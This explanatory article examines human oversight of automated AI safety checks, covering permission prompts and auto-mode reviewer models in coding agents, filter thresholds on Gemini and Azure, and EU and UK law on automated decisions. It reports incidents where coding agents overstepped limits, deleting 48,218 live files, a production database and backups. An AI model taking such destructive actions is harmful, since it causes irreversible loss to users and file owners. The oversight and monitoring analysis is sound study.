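# Human Oversight of Automated AI Safety Decisions: Thresholds, User Settings and Runtime Review

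## What it means to have a human in the loop

Human oversight of automated AI safety decisions is the part people play when software is used to prevent harm by deciding whether to allow, block or flag something that an AI system or its user does. The software may stop a command that an AI agent (a program that works through a task in many steps and picks the steps itself) is about to run, hold back a chatbot's reply, or close an account. A person may approve each decision, watch and step in, or read the records afterward. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for nearly all of this, as Baum and Laux (2026) complain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Their examples are a worker who labels training data and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation, who have very different degrees of control over the outcome.

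### One deletion and the chances to stop it

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, to clean up a project, and the agent is about to run `rm -rf build`. That command deletes the folder "build" and everything in it, without moving anything to a recycle bin. The folder may hold leftover files the agent made ten minutes ago, or the only copy of somebody's work.

The programmer can first act before the session starts, by writing standing rules. Anthropic lets users write rules that always allow, always ask about or never allow a kind of action. For example, the deny rule `Bash(rm *)` blocks commands that begin with `rm`. Deny rules override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules, however specific the weaker rule is. But the user writes a rule before seeing the deletion it will stop or fail to stop. Because the rule matches the text of a command, it doesn't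 block the same program called by its full path, or a script that deletes files in its own code.

When Claude Code is in Manual mode and no rule settles whether a command may run, a permission prompt shows the programmer a short description, the command, and a choice of answers. Nothing runs until the programmer picks one. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, meaning that a decision takes effect only after a person has approved it. Baum and Laux compare the person in this role to a gate. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation offers four answers, two of which also affect later commands. "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a standing rule for later sessions in the same project, and "Yes, and switch to auto mode" passes later decisions to a separate AI model that approves or denies actions in the person's place. A single answer can therefore approve the current command and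 remove the programmer from many later decisions.

Once the command is running, the programmer can still watch and try to interrupt it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. They place the border between in the loop and on the loop using an older scale of automation, where the computer acts if the human approves at one step and gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts at the next. If the programmer is away and doesn't respond, the folder is kept under the approval rule but deleted under the veto rule.

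A person also needs time to stop a system midway, and software may act too fast to allow it. In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to work on copies of a set of files and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which draws on the developer's Reddit post, the test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", folders that point to another place on the disk, and these pointed to the live files. The agent wrote its own cleanup script. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the script had a safeguard for the junctions themselves but none for the folders nested beneath them, and that it removed 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, more than 450 a second. A developer watching the screen would have needed to understand the mistake almost at once for a stop switch to help much.

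Once an action has run, a person can only try to repair the damage. Claude Code has a rewind function that takes snapshots of files, but Anthropic warns that it restores only changes made through the agent's own editing tools, so it would not bring back a folder deleted with `rm`. The developer in the September case also lost the version history that Git kept on the same machine. Another company, PocketOS, lost its backups when a coding agent made a single call to its cloud provider that deleted the storage volume holding them. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the call involved no confirmation step and that the newest remaining restore point was months old. A closed account is easier to restore on appeal, since the company can usually just reopen it.

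### What is left when nobody reviews at runtime

Runtime is the period when the system is acting, after someone has set it up and before its effects have happened. Many systems now have no human review during runtime. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in auto mode, where Anthropic says a second model reviews actions "instead of you".

The programmer keeps a good deal of influence after the change. Their deny and ask rules still apply. The reviewing model treats a sentence such as "don't push" in the conversation as a reason to block, although the instruction can drop out when the software shortens a long conversation. Claude Code lists blocked actions, and the programmer can approve one to let the agent try again. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts come back until the programmer approves one.

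The loss is that no person sees the particular command and folder before the command runs. When the check wrongly blocks an action, the user gets a notice and is annoyed, just as a wrongly closed account leads to an appeal. But the check sends no notice when it wrongly allows a deletion, so someone has to discover the damage. Settings, logs and appeals can therefore do much to correct a check that is too strict, but rather less to correct one that is too lax, at least where the harm is permanent.

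A system can require human approval only for the steps that matter, rather than for every step or none. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines published instructions that keep coding agents working without a prompt for every step. Human approval appears in 36 percent of them, concentrated where actions are destructive, financial, external or in live systems. The paper recommends putting the human checkpoint on the irreversible step. This requires a way to tell which step is irreversible, which is the job of the automated check.

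### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

The simplest automated check is a model that scores each case, say from 0 to 100, for how likely it is to be harmful. A threshold is the score above which the check blocks a case or escalates it, meaning passes it to a person. With two thresholds, the check has three outcomes. For example, actions scoring under 40 might run, those over 90 might be blocked, and those in between might go to the programmer.

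Suppose a check reviews 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful before any check, is 1 in 100. If the check stops 8 of the 10 harmful actions, its miss rate is 2 in 10. If it also stops 99 of the 990 harmless actions, its false alarm rate is 1 in 10. It has then stopped 107 actions, of which only 8 were harmful. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any check.

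In a stream where 100 of the 1,000 actions are harmful, the same check stops 80 harmful actions and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so nearly half its alarms are right. Harm is usually rare, so even a fairly good check sends a reviewer mostly harmless cases. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions. In the first stream, it might cut false alarms from 99 to 20 and let 5 harmful actions through instead of 2.

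A person who sees only escalated cases cannot correct mistakes in the others. However careful they are, they never see the harmful actions that scored under 40.

The score is also a guess from partial information. `rm -rf build` is harmless if the agent created the folder this morning but may be a disaster if the folder was there before. By default, Claude Code's reviewer therefore allows ordinary file operations in the working directory but blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also blocks a forced deletion when the target is a variable whose value it cannot find in the conversation. When Claude Code itself sends the request to the reviewer, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so that hostile text in them cannot directly influence the verdict. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the reviewer judges the deletion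 without having read what is in the folder.

### Being present and having an effect

A programmer who presses "Yes" 107 times is in the loop each time, but this may not prevent any harm. In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy met to work on this problem at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes human oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically at runtime, with the aim of sufficiently reducing risks.

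*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the same meeting, gives the longer working definition. Oversight must be deliberate, meaning that somebody has the job and the training for it. One or more people monitor how an AI system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The paper's measure of effectiveness is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and a person's mere presence in the process does not count towards it.

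Their framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In the deletion example, the task layer holds the agent, the project and the programmer who wants it tidied. The oversight layer holds whoever is supposed to catch a bad deletion, and the tools, time and authority they have to do so. With a coding agent, the overseer is usually the same programmer, who wants the job finished but is also supposed to be suspicious of it. The overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then goes back to monitoring.

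Gaube and colleagues also divide the oversight layer into three levels by how far each is from a single case. Real-time oversight handles an individual case, such as one deletion. Systemic oversight covers many decisions together, as when an engineer reviews a month of false alarms and then adjusts the model. Compliance oversight checks that the whole arrangement meets laws and contracts. People at one level can pass problems to another, so a programmer who keeps seeing the same mistaken block can report it to people who can change the check.

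What a person needs in order to have an effect is the subject of Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They give four conditions, and all four must hold:

- **Causal power.** The "No" button must really prevent the deletion. Sterz and colleagues exclude mere observers and people who have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.
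- **Epistemic access.** The person must know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would avert it.
- **Self-control.** The person must be able to decide and to follow through, which includes being able to keep paying attention. If the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, it fails this condition.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person must want to reduce the risk.

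In the September deletion, a prompt showing the developer the command that launched the cleanup script would have met only part of this list. The developer would have had causal power, because answering "No" would have stopped the script. But they would have lacked the knowledge to see the danger, because the fault lay in how the script handled folders beneath the junctions, which the command did not show. Baum and Laux conclude more generally that a person who must click "approve" on everything, and does so without judging, is in the loop but is not an overseer. Gaube and colleagues call the worst version an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

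Reviewers also need enough time to know whether a decision is right. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was a set of design workshops, so it did not measure how many errors participants missed, but it shows that having a person check every decision can quickly require more staff.

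Automation bias and approval fatigue both make a human in the loop less effective. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, and it can occur on the very first case. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as the number of permission prompts grows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who end up paying little attention to what they approve. The rarity of harmful requests adds to the fatigue, since a person whose last fifty prompts were harmless has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

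### What "better" can mean

Whether human review improves these decisions depends on what is measured, and studies measure different things. The obvious measure is harm prevented, which is how many of the 10 bad actions the check and the person stopped between them. Another is how much harmless work was allowed through, because a reviewer who refuses everything prevents all harm but makes the agent useless. Reporting only one of these measures can make almost any reviewer look good.

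Fairness is a third measure. Two checks with the same overall error rates can differ in whom they hurt, for instance if one closes the accounts of people who write in a second language far more often. Human reviewers sometimes notice this, but they also overrule accurate or fair outputs, as Sterz and colleagues point out in their survey of earlier work. A study of fairness therefore has to count the errors reviewers add as well as those they remove.

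A human in the loop can also provide accountability, as someone who can explain a decision, answer for it and change it. A person can do this without making the decisions any more accurate, but risks becoming a scapegoat. Gaube and colleagues describe how blame for a failure can move from a system's designers to its overseer. Human review can also increase trust without improving accuracy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines two hospitals that use a tool called DocBot to plan treatment, one with doctors reviewing the plans and one without. Patients may well trust the first hospital more even if the doctors' approval never improves a plan, or if the doctors have no authority to change one. The article finds strong evidence that human involvement makes people more willing to accept AI, and much weaker evidence that it reduces the risks.

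The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a person who takes over when the system fails, a person who detects its errors, and a person and system that together do better than either alone. The last is the hardest to achieve. If a study compares human review with no safeguard, a reviewer may beat that baseline and still do worse than the automated check would have done alone.

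## How adjusting a threshold differs from overriding a decision

Suppose a chatbot company receives 10,000 requests in a day, 50 of them harmful. A check scores each request, and the company can run it at a strict setting or a loose one. The figures in this example are invented.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
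|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 | 5 | about 498 | about 8% |
| Loose | 35 | 15 | about 100 | about 26% |

If the company switches from strict to loose, the check lets through 10 more harmful requests and about 398 more harmless ones, or roughly 40 harmless requests for each harmful one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm. Sparing 40 users an annoyance may justify allowing one rude poem, but hardly one set of instructions for poisoning a neighbour. The company makes this change without looking at any individual request, so nobody there knows which harmful and harmless requests will now get through.

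The tradeoff between two settings can also change when the settings themselves don't. Suppose harmful requests rise to 500 a day and the check's error rates stay the same. The loose setting now lets through 100 more harmful requests than the strict one and spares 380 harmless ones, which is fewer than 4 for each additional harmful request. A company that chose the loose setting when it spared 40 for each would have no reason to reconsider unless it tracked how many requests were harmful, and it may have only the same imperfect check to count them with.

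A threshold also treats all cases with the same score alike. If a novelist's murder scene and a real threat both score 70, every possible threshold either blocks both or allows both. A person who reads both can override the block on the scene and leave the threat blocked. In an override, a person reverses the system's decision in one case, based on knowledge of that case. If the person judges correctly, this can remove an error without adding one of the opposite kind.

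Baum and Laux describe setting a threshold as anticipatory control, in which a person shapes a process before it runs and cannot change an individual decision. Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking. The driver has no time to correct the braking, but may be able to adjust beforehand how easily it triggers. They count this as human control only if the person can review how the system has behaved and revise the setting. Being able to adjust a safety check's threshold therefore gives a user little control without a record of what the check blocked and allowed.

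### What a genuine override needs

The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues describe an effective overseer in general. Applied to a single decision, they mean that the person must see the case in time, have some information that does not come from the system, and have the authority to reverse the decision. The reversal must also take effect. An override can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the others.

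A person who cannot see what a filter blocked can respond only to the fact that it was blocked. According to Google's *Safety settings*, when a filter on the Gemini models stops a response, the developer's program receives an error code without the blocked text. The developer knows that a safety filter was responsible but cannot tell whether it made a mistake. The developer can then only reword the request or loosen the filter for every later request, so a complaint about one reply can lead to a change that affects everybody.

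A slow review can still be in time if it comes before the decision takes effect. Baum and Laux accept a reviewer who checks a batch of decisions long after the system made them, as long as the system holds the batch until then. In the September deletion, a developer who reached the stop button ten seconds late would have lost more than 4,500 files.

Independent information is the easiest condition to overlook. A moderator might see only a score of 92 and a one-line summary written by the same model. If the model misread a joke as a threat, the summary repeats the mistake, and the moderator can disagree only by guessing. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could in principle reach the same judgement by other means. A radiologist who looks at the scan and knows the patient's history can, even if software has marked the suspicious areas. The question is harder for a clinician who has worked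 for years with an early-warning system in intensive care and has learned to recognise danger the way the model does. This clinician may overrule individual alerts and still miss the same dangers the system misses. Independence is a matter of degree, since nobody can investigate every case from scratch, and a reviewer who ignored the system would throw away useful evidence.

Gaube and colleagues count a reviewer's permissions, skill, tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility as parts of their authority. A moderator with formal authority has a strong reason not to use it if their manager questions every reversal but never questions a decision to agree with the system. When several people share the work, each may also assume that another will step in.

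Finally, a reversal has to change what the system does. A moderator might reopen an account at noon, and the same check might close it again that night because the account's score has not changed. In Claude Code, an action that the user approves for retry doesn't run until the agent tries it again.

Meeting all these conditions takes time. At the strict setting in the example above, the check blocks about 543 requests a day. If a reviewer needs five minutes to review each one properly, that is 45 hours of work a day, compared with about 11 hours at the loose setting. The threshold therefore determines how much proper review the company can manage. Loosening it makes the workload manageable but lets through 10 more harmful requests that no reviewer sees.

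### What Gemini and Azure let customers change

Developers who build products on Gemini can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around the filters. Each filter can be set to "Off", "Block few", "Block some" or "Block most". The default is "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers them safe enough for most uses without a filter. Turning a filter off removes a second check, but the model may still refuse on its own. Google does not let anyone adjust its protections against a few severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to its *Understand and configure safety settings*.

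These filters in the Gemini API, the interface that developers' programs call, block content according to how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe it is. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may get the higher probability, although the second describes something worse. A developer who picks "Block few" to stop only the worst content will instead stop the content that the filter rates as most likely to be unsafe. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the version for its cloud customers uses both probability and severity by default for requests that a program sends, while the settings in the web console use probability alone.

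Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which hosts models from OpenAI and others, grades content by severity. Its filters cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and by default they block anything of medium or high severity in both prompts and responses. Any customer can make them stricter or looser, but a customer needs Microsoft's approval to switch them off or to have them label content without blocking it. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, only "managed customers" can request this, and it is not currently possible to become one. Within the customer's organisation, the person who configures the filters must have at least the role of account owner.

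A customer can attach one set of filters to a model and another to an agent that uses the model. The agent's set then replaces the model's entirely. In Microsoft's example, the agent's filters check for violence in what the user writes and in the final answer but not in the agent's use of tools, so tool use goes unchecked whatever the model's settings.

The direction of the scale is confusing too. Microsoft describes the "Low" threshold as flagging content of low severity and higher, but in the same line calls it the least restrictive setting. This is a contradiction, since a filter that stops mild content as well as severe content is stricter. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, describes spending four hours with Azure support staff, who recommended "high" to allow more content. When Kumar tried it, "high" blocked more.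 This is one customer's post, but it shows a weakness of adjusting thresholds. Someone who overrides a decision knows which way they have changed it, whereas someone who moves a slider the wrong way may find out only from complaints.

A strict setting also doesn't guarantee that a check takes place. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the developer can tell only by looking for an error message in the results. With a permission prompt, by contrast, nothing runs until somebody answers.

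### The controls side by side

| Control | Who holds it | Do they see the case? | In time? | Information from outside the system? | Can they reverse the decision? | Who bears a wrong "allow"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's adjustable filters | The app's developer | No | Acts only in advance | No | No, only later decisions change | The app's users, and people they write to or about |
| Azure's content filters | The customer's account owner, within Microsoft's limits | No | Acts only in advance | No | No, only later decisions change | The app's users, and people they write to or about |
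| "Don't ask again" rule | The user | Only the first one | Only for the first one | Only for the first one | No, later commands run without a question | The user, and the owners of any files or data in reach |
| Permission prompt | The user | Yes, as a command and a short description | Yes | Only if they go and check | Yes | The user, and the owners of any files or data in reach |
| Stop button | The user | Only if watching | Only if the action is slow | Only if they go and check | Partly: it halts the rest and undoes nothing | The user, and the owners of any files or data in reach |
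| Appeal | The provider's reviewer, when the affected person asks | Yes | No, the decision has taken effect | Yes, from the person who appeals | Yes, if the effect is reversible | People who may not know there is anything to appeal |

The permission prompt comes closest to a genuine override, though users must find the independent information themselves. Choosing "Don't ask again" on the same screen does nearly the opposite. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that such clicks steadily widen what an agent may do, and finds no principled way to narrow it again in any of the 21 production agent systems it examined. The paper traces the deletion of a production database by the coding company Replit's agent in July 2025 to an overly broad setting that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task.

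Users often cannot choose which of these controls they get. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by its permission settings, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser. They conclude that commercial agents tend towards one of two extremes, many prompts or little control.

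### Who may loosen a filter, and who bears the risk

There is a good argument for letting people loosen filters. A crime writer, a historian of genocide and a nurse asking about overdoses all have honest reasons to want fewer blocks, and they know their purposes better than a provider does. Google gives the example of a developer writing video game dialogue, who may accept more content that the filter rates as dangerous. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) cites a survey in which a slim majority of participants (52.4 percent) preferred a personal setting to a platform-wide default for moderating hate speech.

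The argument for letting people set their own thresholds is strongest when the person who moves the threshold also bears the result. Someone who lets more hateful posts into their own feed mostly affects themselves. But if someone loosens a harassment filter so they can write to a former partner with fewer interruptions, the former partner receives the messages and cannot move the threshold. The former partner probably doesn't know the threshold exists and isn't told when a check lets something through. The power to override a decision doesn't help the former partner either if it belongs to the user, who wants the messages sent. Protecting the former partner requires a limit the user cannot change or a reviewer who does not answer to the user.

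The third party may also be someone the user wishes well. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose AI agent answers her email, arranges meetings and declines low-priority requests. If the agent turns away a student who needed help or forwards an unpublished manuscript, the student or the manuscript's author is harmed, but only the head of the group writes the agent's rules. The paper therefore requires that others be able to challenge the rules, and that people affected by the agent contribute when the head of the group reviews its behaviour. The principle is sound, but the student can't challenge a rule before learning that it caused the refusal, and by then the student has already gone without the meeting.

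Providers could keep control of the settings that put others at risk, and they partly do. Google's fixed filters cover harms that fall largely on people outside the conversation. But harassment and hate speech also harm other people, and Google's filters for them are adjustable and off by default in newer Gemini models. Google seems to decide which filters to fix more by how severe the harm is than by who suffers it. Microsoft keeps a minimum level of filtering for most customers and makes them responsible for following its code of conduct. Customers owe that duty to Microsoft, and the target of a harassing message has no control over the settings. Organisations can add their own limits between the provider's and the user's. Anthropic, for example, lets administrators impose deny rules that developers cannot remove, although a developer's own exception can cancel some of an organisation's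 softer rules.

Some people face more filter errors because of the language they write in. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages, including English, German and Chinese, and warns that accuracy and false alarm rates may vary in others. A company that picks a threshold after testing in English may therefore give customers who write in Polish a different balance between missed harmful content and false alarms.

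### The case for deciding in advance

Baum and colleagues make the best case for setting controls before an agent acts. Their example is an email agent that handles dozens of items an hour. If its owner approved each one, she would lose the benefit of having an agent, and if she only checked totals occasionally, she would miss much of what she cares about. They propose that she specify the agent's purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh, and when it should hand a decision back to her. She can test draft rules on simulated cases, let the agent work, inspect what it did, and revise the rules.

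Rules and thresholds have advantages over judgement on the spot. The same score gets the same treatment each time. A company can test a new threshold on past requests before applying it to customers, and Microsoft advises customers to test changes away from live systems, attack their own configuration and measure again after each change. The person setting a rule or threshold also has time to think, which a programmer answering a prompt in the middle of another task often does not.

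Some errors show up only across many cases. In a second version of the email example, the agent declines each meeting for a reasonable reason, either because the slot is taken or because the topic is minor. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The head of the group could review every refusal, find nothing to override, and still be failing her students. She can see the problem only by looking at the refusals together, and she can correct it only by changing a rule.

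This argument supports rules strongly and sliders less so, because moving a Gemini filter from "Block some" to "Block few" expresses none of the purposes or considerations that Baum and colleagues have in mind. They also don't want advance control to replace intervention, since the conditions for handing a decision back exist so that a person can intervene in the right cases. A standing rule that the agent must always ask before a certain kind of action works this way, because the user decides in advance to review those cases when they arise.

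Rules set in advance can fail in cases that nobody foresaw. The head of the group may reasonably tell her agent to decline unsolicited media requests, and then a long-standing collaborator writes to her as a journalist. Baum and colleagues accept that no fuller wording of the rule could have prevented this. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about coding agents, which discover new sub-tasks as they work, so a user cannot list every permission beforehand. Even whether it is safe to delete all temporary files in a project depends on how the user works. Handing unusual cases to a person helps only when the system recognises them as unusual.

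### Settings that few people change

Control in advance also depends on people using it. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found in 2024 that only about a quarter of social media users had ever used the tools that control what content they see. Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues (2025), in *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?*, tested how design affects this choice in a randomised trial with 3,500 UK adults who signed up to a mock platform. Participants chose between "All content types", which put 12 sensitive posts in a feed of 24, and "Reduced sensitive content", which put in 2. The reduced feed was chosen by 24 percent of participants when the sign-up page pre-selected neither option and by 15 percent when it pre-selected all content. Adding examples of sensitive content to the page raised the figure to 29 percent.

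Participants could change their choice after browsing. In the group with no default, 87 percent kept their first choice, and people whom the default had steered towards all content were no more likely to switch than the others. The trial cannot show whether most had no strong preference or whether a choice sticks once people have made it. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers pre-selected the reduced feed, and 42 percent kept it, according to Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026). The share of people with the stricter setting thus ranged from 15 to 42 percent depending on which option was pre-selected, although the 42 percent figure comes from a separate, exploratory test.

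People do care about such settings, however. In another trial, with more than 3,650 adults, Ofcom (2025) found that over seven in ten used content controls when the page offered more detailed choices. People seem more likely to express their preferences in response to a well-designed question at sign-up than through a menu several screens deep.

All of these trials used mock platforms and asked adults what they themselves wanted to see. A developer choosing a filter for a product has more expertise and more at stake, so the percentages are only a rough guide to developers' choices. But a developer who never changes the settings gets the provider's defaults, which turn off the adjustable filters on the newer Gemini models and block everything the filter rates as medium severity or higher on Azure.

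## What the law requires of human oversight

Laws limit a company's freedom to decide how much people take part in its automated decisions. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, in several laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate products. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose data an organisation uses, and the Digital Services Act applies to online services such as social networks. The drafters of these laws did not have coding agents in mind, so it is not obvious which safety checks the laws cover.

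### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

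- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions;
- remain aware of their own possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

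The requirement on overriding applies "in any particular situation", so an adjustable threshold alone would not meet it. The stop button is also harder to provide than it sounds, since halting the script partway through the September deletion would hardly have left the files in a safe state.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Having a person monitor the system and intervene when needed can be enough, if this suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. The exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

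In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no EU law before the AI Act that named a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why Parliament and the member states chose automation bias. The text only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual isn't enough. The same article requires oversight to be effective, they reason, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't achieve that.

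Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the duty concerning automation bias falls only on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload, training and accountability, which are up to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the duty into that article too.

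Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. One bad approval rarely shows that the reviewer was biased, so an investigator would need many decisions, or an expert who could, for instance, check the time stamps for approvals that were too quick. Someone must also know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier take the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. The selection is unfair by the provider's measure, but the employer may review the candidates and judge it fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. An overseer who approved the result could therefore have been either careless or correct.

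### When these duties begin

Article 14 does not apply yet. The duties for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The new dates are fixed, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so further delay to the standards will not move them automatically.

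A system on the market before its application date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether software updated every few weeks stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant design changes.

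### Article 22 of the GDPR and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The article therefore often allows an automated decision to take effect before a human reviews it.

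Having an employee click a button at the end does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated, according to joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2018. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement must be more than a token gesture.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving their score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the number. SCHUFA outlined its method but would not disclose how it weighted the data, arguing that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred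 the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants' protection would have a gap, because the bank would have to explain a calculation that only SCHUFA understood.

### What the judgment implies for thresholds

Suppose a marketplace scores its sellers for suspected fraud. It closes accounts scoring over 90, sends those between 60 and 90 to a moderator, and leaves the rest alone. The closures are plainly automated, even though an employee chose the threshold of 90, because no person takes part in the decision to close a particular account.

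The cases between 60 and 90 are less clear. If the moderator closes 980 of 1,000 accounts in this range in a month, a court could find, after SCHUFA, that the score decided those cases too. The moderator might answer that the score is usually right, and that anyone who investigated properly would have closed the same accounts. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and a careful moderator with a good score could agree with it as often as a moderator who isn't reading the files. The company would therefore need other evidence that the moderator's judgement makes a difference.

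Because the threshold sets the moderator's workload, moving it can also change the legal position. If the company lowers it from 60 to 40 and the number of cases rises from 1,000 to 4,000, a moderator with 160 working hours has 2.4 minutes for each case instead of 9.6. More cases now pass through human hands, but the moderator will probably lean harder on the score, so the process may move closer to an automated one in law. (All the figures for the marketplace are invented.)

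If the marketplace buys its scores from another company, that company may legally be the one making the decisions, as SCHUFA was. A person affected may also be entitled to a useful explanation. In February 2025, the Court ruled that handing over an algorithm was not enough, in a case about an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract of 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. It suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. When a threshold decides the result, such an explanation comes close to telling people what put them on the wrong side of it.

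Article 22 gives much less protection to someone harmed by a case that scored below the threshold. If the marketplace leaves a fraudulent seller's account open, the cheated customer would have trouble showing that the score was a decision about them.

### Changes to Article 22 and to UK law

The July 2026 regulation amended the AI Act but not the GDPR. In a separate bill in November 2025, the Commission had proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The bill would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

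The UK has already replaced its version, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with new articles under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's data protection provisions are all now in force, according to *Human review*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. For most others, a company may let software make significant decisions, provided it tells people, hears their objections, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. A British marketplace could therefore close accounts automatically at a score of 90 and provide human review on request, without having to fit one of the old exceptions. *Human review* still describes the older right not to be subject to such decisions.

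### How regulators tell real review from token review

The ICO expects reviewers to have suitable qualifications, training and a manageable caseload. They should be independent and able to influence senior managers. The organisation should log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and should set out in advance how it will sample decisions and what error rate it will tolerate. It should also be able to re-examine decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable, since their corrections can introduce new errors into the system.

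The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers similar ground in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) and adds cases where human oversight failed. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the power to change a person's group, but they had too many clients and little guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare claimants, but their targets rewarded them for the number of notices issued.

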